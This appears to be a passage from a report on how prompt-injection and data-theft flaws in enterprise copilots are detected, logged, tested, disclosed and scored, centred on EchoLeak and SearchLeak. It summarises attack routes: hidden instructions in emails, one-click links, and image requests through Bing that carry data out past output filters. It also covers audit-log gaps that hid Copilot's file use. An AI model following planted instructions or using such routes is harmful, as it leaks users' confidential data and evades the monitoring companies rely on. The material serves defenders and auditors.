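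A detector's score also depends on how testers assemble the collection. In 2025 Microsoft released more than 370,000 prompts from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which over 800 people tried to defeat injection defences. This data is very useful for training a detector, but if a vendor trains on most of it and tests on the rest, many of the test prompts may closely resemble the training prompts and inflate the score. To see how the detector handles unfamiliar attacks, testers could keep every prompt from certain participants, or of a certain type, out of the training data. A still harder test would let skilled people revise their attacks after each failure. In CAISI's tests of a model, new attacks worked much better than old ones, so a detector's score against old attacks could also be misleading.

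The harmless texts need as much care. If testers use only short, simple messages, the false alarm rate will be lower than in a real mailbox, where IT departments often send instructions and security newsletters quote attacks.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company receives a million emails, 10 of which contain planted instructions. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious emails and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would flag about 10 malicious emails and about 1,000 harmless ones.

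| | Malicious emails | Harmless emails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 | About 1,000 | About 1,010 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | About 998,990 | About 998,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The detector produces about 1,000 false alerts for every 10 true ones, so an alert has only about a 1% chance of being real. Harmless emails outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a low false alarm rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change the result. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from about 0.1% to about 0.001%.

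If the engineering firm receives 20,000 emails a day, it will receive a million in 50 days. Its staff would see about 20 false alerts a day and a real one every five days. Checking them at five minutes each would take over an hour and a half a day. The firm could manage that, but after days of only false alarms, someone may well dismiss the real one.

During a mass attack, a much larger share of the same detector's alerts would be real. If 1,000 of the million emails were malicious, the share would be about half.

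Microsoft (2026) describes a search rule that produced many more false alerts. Its researchers wrote the rule to find emails that used hidden characters to conceal instructions for AI assistants. The first version also flagged harmless messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which use similar characters. After the researchers excluded these emojis, most of the remaining hits came from email security systems and from people testing the technique.

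The rule flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The researchers examined a sample and found no instructions to an AI assistant. Spammers were using the trick to get offers of business finance past email filters. Judging by the sample, nearly all of these hits were false alarms for prompt injection, although the messages were worth blocking as phishing. It would have been wrong to report the jump as a wave of attacks on copilots. The rule was a research tool, not a finished product, so its results do not measure the accuracy of Defender's new check.

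Automatic quarantine avoids some of the work because nobody has to read each alert before the system acts, but false alarms then hide legitimate emails. In the example, the company would not see about 1,000 legitimate messages, perhaps including an order or a legal notice. Microsoft automatically quarantines only high-confidence threats, which should reduce this loss but probably lets more attacks through. It also lets administrators exempt senders whose mail it wrongly blocks, but an attacker who takes over an exempt sender's account could exploit the exemption.

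Combining two signals can help more than improving one. Suppose the company raises an alert only if Copilot reads a flagged email and then produces a link or image with an unfamiliar address. If this happens after 1% of the false alarms, the company would get 10 false alerts alongside alerts for up to 10 real attacks. But it would miss thefts that go through a familiar address such as Bing's.

### What the audit log records

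Copilot's audit log, kept for later investigation, should show who made a request and which files Copilot used to answer it. Microsoft keeps these records for up to 180 days on its standard plan and up to a year on its premium plan, with an option to extend this to 10 years. A customer on the standard plan who heard about ReLeak on 3 December 2026 could therefore search back only to early June.

After a theft, investigators can use the log to identify which files the attacker might have taken. But a record that Copilot read a contract doesn't show that the contract left the company. To establish that, investigators would also need to know what Copilot's answer contained and which addresses the browser or Microsoft's servers contacted afterwards.

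On 4 July 2025, while testing another product, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Copilot's audit log was incomplete. His article *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that for certain requests Copilot summarised a file and the log did not show that it had used the file. An employee who wanted to copy files before joining a competitor could have used this gap to hide it. Because Korman found the gap by chance, ordinary requests may also have left incomplete records.

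Korman reported the gap to Microsoft, which completed its fix on 17 August. He said Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", declined to give it a CVE number, and told him it had no plans to notify customers. He objected that companies which rely on the log for legal compliance needed to know that their earlier records might be wrong. This is a strong objection, because the fix could not restore records that were already missing.

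According to heise's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had described the problem before Korman's report, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. The article's headline, which says that Copilot "falsified" the logs, is too strong, because the logs were missing information but nobody has shown that they contained invented entries.

Some independent evidence suggests that the fix worked. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) repeated the kind of request that had caused the problem and found the files in the log. Microsoft also keeps a separate record of Copilot conversations in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, which compliance staff can search. Comparing the two records is a good way to look for omissions.

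Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that four kinds of administrative change in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants (agents), left no record in August 2025. Microsoft had documented them as logged by default. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off its conversation log without leaving the security team a record of either change. The audit log would not have captured the anonymous conversations either, because it records Copilot interactions only for signed-in users.

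Microsoft fixed the problem, and in October Datadog confirmed that all four changes appeared in the log. When Datadog tested again in November, two of them were missing. In January one appeared some of the time, and in March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the fault. Datadog sells monitoring software and benefits from such findings, but Microsoft itself had reproduced the original problem. A customer who had tested only in October would have concluded the logs were reliable.

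### The case for built-in controls

Microsoft expects some injections to succeed, so it advises developers to add layers of defense that contain them. If three independent layers each stopped 90% of attacks, one attack in a thousand would get through.

Layers of defense are rarely independent against a skilled attacker, who can study them one at a time, so multiplying their individual bypass rates overstates the protection. Layers still make an attack harder. The researchers who found EchoLeak bypassed four layers, but they needed a flaw in each, and Microsoft could stop the attack by fixing any one of them.

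Hard blocks are the strongest part of the vendors' case. A rule that removes every outside image works equally well however an attack is worded, so an adaptive attacker has to find another way to get data out instead of rewording the attack. Permissions also apply whatever the planted text says. These protections hold only if the rules cover the right cases and the software enforces them correctly. CW1226324 was an enforcement failure, and the Bing leaks went through an exception in the rule.

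Vendors can also fix a flaw in a cloud product for every customer at once. Some companies take months to update software they install themselves, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. When EchoLeak became public, Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had already fixed the flaw and that customers were unaffected.

This arrangement also makes customers depend on the vendor's timetable. Microsoft took roughly three months or more to fix ReLeak's image attack after Cato reported it, and customers could not install a repair sooner. A faulty change can reach many customers at once. Central repair is still probably a large benefit overall, since most companies would be slower to fix such flaws themselves.

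### What a customer can check alone

Customers can test whether the controls work as documented, even though they can't inspect Microsoft's classifier or its servers. Most of these tests need only a canary and a test account.

| Control | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for labelled items | Put a canary in a labelled email or file and ask Copilot about it | Copilot does not reveal the canary |
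| Rule for outside email | Send a canary from an outside account and ask about it | Copilot cannot find the email |
| Audit log | Ask Copilot to summarise a test file | The log names the file |
| Record of agent changes | Change the settings of a test agent | The log shows each change |
| Alert settings | Trigger a DLP rule on purpose | The right person receives the alert |

Office365ITPros ran the first test with an email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot found the message but withheld its contents because of the label. Microsoft's fix had already reached the author's tenant, so the test showed that the rule was working again but could not show what Copilot had done with labelled emails the week before.

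Each test also needs a comparison. If Copilot does not mention a labelled canary, the rule may have worked, or the search may have missed the email. The tester should create a second email that differs only in having no label and a different canary. If Copilot returns the unlabelled canary but not the labelled one, the rule is the likely reason. If it returns neither, the test is inconclusive about the rule.

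A test with canaries only in the inbox would have missed CW1226324, which affected Sent Items and Drafts. Testers should cover each folder and file store that holds confidential material, and repeat the test in each program where employees use Copilot, since controls can differ between programs. After changing a DLP rule, they should wait at least four hours before testing it. Datadog allowed 24 hours for log entries to arrive before treating them as missing.

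VentureBeat recommends testing labelled messages every month. That is a sensible minimum, but a fault that appeared the day after a test could go unnoticed for a month. Because the test is simple, a company could automate it and run it every week and after any announced change to Copilot. Vendors don't announce every change, so a fixed schedule is safer than testing only after announced ones.

VentureBeat also recommends Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot, as protection against both injections and software faults. It is a good precaution for a site full of contracts, and a customer can test it with a canary in the same way. It covers only SharePoint, so it would not have blocked Copilot's access to the emails in CW1226324.

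Permissions are a good first thing to test in Gemini Enterprise, because customers set up some of the access controls themselves. A tester can place a canary in a database table that a test user can't open, then ask the assistant about it from that user's account.

These tests can't replace an attempt to steal data from a trial tenant. Even that attempt won't measure the classifier's detection rate, because a few dozen of the company's own attacks are too small and familiar a sample.

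Dated results are also useful after a fault becomes public. If the engineering firm's labelled canary stayed hidden in every folder on 5 January and appeared on 12 January, the firm would know which week to investigate first, even if the vendor never said when the fault began.

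## How findings are disclosed, scored and publicised

A company can test its own copilot for known weaknesses, but it learns of new flaws only when the finder or the vendor publishes them. Security researchers normally report a flaw to the vendor privately, wait for a fix and then publish. The vendor usually publishes a CVE record too, which is a short public entry with an identifying number. Customers of a cloud product often hear of a flaw only after the vendor has fixed it.

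### From private report to publication

EchoLeak took about five months to go from private report to public record.

| Date in 2025 | Event | What customers could know |
|---|---|---|
| January | Aim Labs finds the flaw and reports it to Microsoft | Nothing |
| April | Microsoft reserves a CVE number (9 April) and attempts a first fix | Nothing |
| May | Microsoft finds related problems and completes the fix on its servers | Nothing, as there is no update to install |
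| 11 June | Microsoft publishes the CVE record and Aim Labs explains the attack | That the flaw had existed, how it worked and that Microsoft had fixed it |

The reservation date comes from the copy of the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports the April and May repairs. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a fix. He attributed this partly to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

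There is a good case for keeping a flaw like this secret until it is fixed. The attack needed only an email, and no administrator setting would have stopped it, so an early announcement would have helped attackers more than customers. The case for secrecy is weaker for the weeks between the completed fix and 11 June, although Aim also had to consider other vendors whose products might share the flaw.

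On 11 June, a customer on Microsoft's standard plan could search its audit log back to mid-December 2024, before Aim's discovery. But Copilot was probably still leaving some file summaries out of that log, a fault Microsoft fixed only in August, so a search that found no sign of theft would not have ruled one out.

Aim had also given Fortune the story in advance. Goldman's article is timestamped 8:00 New York time, about 80 minutes before the CVE record's timestamp. The delay did no harm because the fix was already in place, but a security team that relied on CVE records would have learned of the vulnerability after Fortune's readers did.

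Microsoft published the CVE record for SearchLeak on 4 June 2026, and Varonis explained the attack on 15 June. Varonis does not say when it reported the flaw. Microsoft probably knew about it by 30 April, when it reserved the CVE number according to OpenCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), although vendors can reserve numbers in advance.

For those 11 days, customers had little information. Microsoft described SearchLeak in one sentence, as a command injection that let an attacker disclose information over a network. It used the same sentence for the font attack that Rehberger found, and gave both flaws the same title as EchoLeak. The descriptions did not show which attack began with a link, which with a document and which with an email. The EchoLeak record has only a dash for the affected version, because customers of a cloud service do not choose a version.

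Until recently, a cloud flaw might have had no CVE record. Microsoft (2022) explained that, under a 2019 rule, a cloud flaw could receive a CVE number if customers or others had to act to resolve it. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft promised to issue numbers for critical cloud flaws even when customers don't need to act. This is an improvement, but it makes counts over time misleading, because a rise in Copilot CVEs after June 2024 may partly reflect the new policy. The records are also incomplete. Microsoft refused to issue a number for the audit log flaw, which it rated "important", but issued one for another Copilot flaw with the same rating.

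### How CVSS produces a score

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit organisation for security response teams, maintains it. Microsoft and NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), used version 3.1 to score EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

An analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics. Four describe how hard the attack is: where it can be launched from, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs and whether a user must do something. Three describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether the attacker can alter data) and availability. The last, scope, records whether the damage spreads from the vulnerable component to anything governed by separate access controls.

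When the scope does not change, the base score is the sum of an impact score and an exploitability score, rounded up to one decimal place. For SearchLeak, Microsoft and NIST agreed on a high loss of confidentiality and no other loss, which gives an impact score of about 3.60. They also agreed that an attacker could strike over a network, with low complexity and no privileges. That leaves

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × U

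where U is 0.62 if a user must act and 0.85 if not. The total is 6.43 in the first case and 7.48 in the second, which round up to 6.5 and 7.5. One choice about user interaction therefore accounts for the whole difference between Microsoft's score and the NVD's.

### The dispute over SearchLeak

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives SearchLeak a score of 6.5 and states that exploiting it requires user action. The NVD's change log shows that NIST added its own assessment on 8 June, which states that no user action is required.

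Microsoft's choice fits the published attack better. FIRST defines interaction as required when a user must act before an attacker can exploit the flaw, and the victim of SearchLeak had to click a link. NIST's analyst may have relied on Microsoft's one-sentence description, which does not mention a link, because Varonis published its account a week later. Such disagreements are routine, and NIST publishes tables that compare its values with those of vendors and give its analysts' reasons for differing.

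Microsoft and NIST had also disagreed over EchoLeak, which Microsoft scored 9.3 and NIST 7.5. Microsoft judged that the damage crossed into another scope and that an attacker could alter some data, while NIST disagreed on both points. As a result, NIST's assessments of EchoLeak and SearchLeak are identical on all eight metrics, although only one attack needed a click. A customer who sorted flaws by NVD score would see no difference between them, but Microsoft's scores are almost three points apart.

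Even "no user interaction" is debatable for EchoLeak, because the employee had to ask Copilot a question. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no choice with three values: none, passive and active. EchoLeak would probably count as passive and SearchLeak as active, since the EchoLeak employee was only working normally.

Microsoft also gives each flaw a severity label that does not follow from the CVSS score. The table adds two records from STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) and *CVE-2026-26133* (2026).

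| Copilot flaw | Microsoft's label | Microsoft's CVSS score | CVSS band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger's font attack (CVE-2026-24299) | Critical | 5.3 | Medium |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Critical | 6.5 | Medium |
| CVE-2026-26133 | Important | 7.1 | High |

The flaw with the highest score has the lowest label. Rehberger's flaw scored below SearchLeak only because Microsoft rated the attack's complexity as high.

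Some news outlets misreported the flaw's severity. Microsoft's own record contains both the label "critical" and the 6.5 score, but Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) attributes the label to Varonis and contrasts it with Microsoft's score. The NVD entry had contained both 6.5 and 7.5 since 8 June, but The Next Web rejected the 7.5, reporting that the entry showed 6.5. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported the label and both scores correctly.

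### What the score leaves out

CVSS does not measure how often an attack works. In version 3.1, low complexity means that an attacker "can expect repeatable success". Microsoft and NIST both gave SearchLeak that rating, but neither published a success rate. Version 4.0 explicitly excludes the number of attempts from attack complexity. A separate metric covers attacks that need particular conditions and may take several tries, but analysts can only mark those conditions as present or absent.

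This is a serious omission for language models because, as the security consultancy NCC Group points out, an injection that fails once may succeed when the attacker repeats it. An attack that works half the time and one that works once in a hundred tries could both score 6.5 if an analyst gives them the same metric values. If an attacker tried each once on 500 employees, the first would produce about 250 thefts and the second about five.

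Leaving the success rate out of a CVSS score is defensible, because CVSS describes a reasonable worst case and an attacker who can keep sending emails may need only one success. A vendor should fix a flaw whether the attack works often or rarely. But a customer who wants to know how likely it was that someone stole its data needs the success rate as well as the score.

FIRST also excludes the number of customers affected and the money lost from CVSS. A company can adjust a score for its own circumstances to help decide which software to patch first, but this is of little use when the vendor has already fixed the only copy of the software. Microsoft's adjusted score for SearchLeak, which accounts for the fix and the absence of known attack code, is still 5.7.

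Other ratings have similar problems. EPSS uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw within 30 days. On 16 November 2026, its estimate for EchoLeak was about 7%, higher than for 94% of flaws. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak 18 months earlier, so the estimate does not measure a customer's risk of losing data to it.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated EchoLeak as automatable with total technical impact, and SearchLeak as not automatable with partial impact. The difference in automatability makes sense because SearchLeak needed a click. The difference in impact is harder to defend, since EchoLeak could take only what was already in the model's input, while SearchLeak could make Copilot search the mailbox.

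*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applies CVSS and three other rating methods to 56 attacks on language models and reports that the scores barely varied between types of attack. Language models helped with the ratings, so some of the uniformity may come from the raters. Still, the result is consistent with the Copilot records, where quite different attacks received nearly the same scores.

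### What four kinds of report reveal

A score is only a summary, so readers need the underlying report. The table compares a typical example of each of four kinds.

| Report | Attempts | Failed attacks | Product version | Settings | Way to repeat the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability write-up: Varonis on SearchLeak | Not given | Not given | Product named, no version or test date | Not given | Full steps, but Microsoft has closed the route |
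| Vendor's threat report: Zscaler, January 2026 | One total for all systems | Only as percentages for each type of test | Not given | Not given | None |
| System card: Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 or 200 per scenario | As success rates | Model named | Safeguards on or off | Requires Anthropic's test scenarios |
| Academic paper: Rall and colleagues | 1,068 per model | Yes | Models named | Test assistant described | Largely possible with the same attacks and models |

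The write-up has the fewest numbers but the most detail about how the data got out, which a security team can use to look for similar routes in other products. Zscaler's report covers far more attacks, but a customer cannot use it to identify any control that failed. System cards and academic papers usually provide the best counts, though mostly for a model or a simulated assistant rather than a live copilot.

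The case study *EchoLeak* follows an academic format, gives a clear timeline and proposes defences, but it relies on Aim's account of the attack and reports no trials of its own. Citing it alongside Aim's article therefore does not provide two independent confirmations.

### Who publishes, and what they gain

Many of the people who find these flaws work for companies that sell protection against them and so gain from frightening results. Aim offered temporary defences to clients whose AI agents might have the flaw behind EchoLeak. Gruss told Fortune that he would be "terrified" if he led a company adopting such agents.

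Vendors have the opposite interest, in playing down flaws, and more control over the record. For flaws in its own copilot, Microsoft assigns the CVE number, writes the description, chooses the label, makes the fix and searches its servers for signs of abuse. Outsiders can check little of this. Vendors' scores aren't always lower, however, as Microsoft rated EchoLeak well above NIST's figure.

Customers could supply the missing evidence by testing live copilots with real settings, but they rarely gain from publishing the results. A failure would show attackers where to try, and a good result might help a competitor choose a product. Zscaler combined its customers' tests into totals that don't show how individual systems performed. The public evidence therefore underrepresents ordinary deployments, including those where an attack failed.

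The testers have a strong defence, because they found real flaws that the vendors confirmed and fixed. Microsoft had no commercial reason to accept a false report about Copilot, so its confirmation is better evidence than a second security firm's would be. A firm with a commercial motive can also fund work that might not otherwise happen. Aim's team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot before it found EchoLeak.

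This reply answers the charge that the flaws were invented or trivial, but it doesn't support every claim in a write-up. When Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, it confirmed that an attacker could extract information. It didn't confirm how reliably the attack worked, or that Varonis had extracted the salary files it listed as being at risk. The reply also doesn't support totals such as Zscaler's, which no vendor has confirmed system by system.

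### Efforts at common reporting

Most current work aims to improve severity scoring. On 19 March 2026, OWASP's AIVSS project released version 0.8 of its system for scoring flaws in AI agents (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The system is designed to measure risks specific to agents, and OWASP says it will change as new threats appear. OWASP also published a guide linking AIVSS to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

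Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a common industry scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic proposed on 30 June 2026. Such a scale would miss many copilot leaks, because a copilot can leak a document such as a contract without being jailbroken.

Some scores account for how often an attack succeeds. Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications, adds 0.1 + 0.4 × the success rate to the score of attacks that are easy to carry out, so an easy attack that works every time gains 0.5 points and one that works 20% of the time gains 0.18. In Promptfoo's example, the 20% comes from 2 successes in 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 3% to 56%, and the final score does not show this uncertainty.

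A new score would therefore still need the counts behind it. OWASP's testing guide comes closer to a reporting standard because it calls for testers to give rates and list what they did not test. CAISI set a useful example by publishing results for both one attempt and 25 attempts. For exfiltration from copilots, a short list of required facts would probably help buyers more than another 0-to-10 scale.

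### What a usable report states

The list below sets out those facts and fills them in for SearchLeak from what Varonis and Microsoft published.

| Item | SearchLeak |
|---|---|
| Product and part tested | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, search function |
| Test date or version | Not stated |
| Tenant settings and licences | Not stated |
| Attacker's access | Can send the victim a link, has no account |
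| Victim's action | Clicks the link |
| Victim's permissions | Not stated for the test account |
| Data actually taken | The title of one email, containing a security code |
| Data inferred to be at risk | Other emails, calendar entries and files, listed without a clear separation from what was taken |
| Route out | Image request through Bing |
| Evidence of success | Request received by the attacker's server |
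| Controls that failed | Output filter and content security policy |
| Alerts and log entries | Not stated |
| Attempts, successes and failures | One success shown, no totals |
| Ordinary runs without the attack, for comparison | Not stated |
| Severity | Microsoft: Critical, 6.5. NVD: 7.5 |
| Date reported to vendor | Not stated |
| Date fixed | By 4 June 2026, exact date not stated |
| Known abuse | Microsoft recorded none |
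| Way to repeat the test | Steps published, but the flaw is fixed |
| Tester's commercial interest | Varonis sells data security products, which the article promotes |

Varonis could have filled several of these gaps without running another test. It presumably knew when it reported the flaw, which tenant it used and how many attempts it made before the demonstration worked. Measuring a reliable success rate would have taken many more runs, which Microsoft's rules discourage once a researcher has proved a flaw exists. Outsiders can no longer measure that rate because Microsoft has closed the route.
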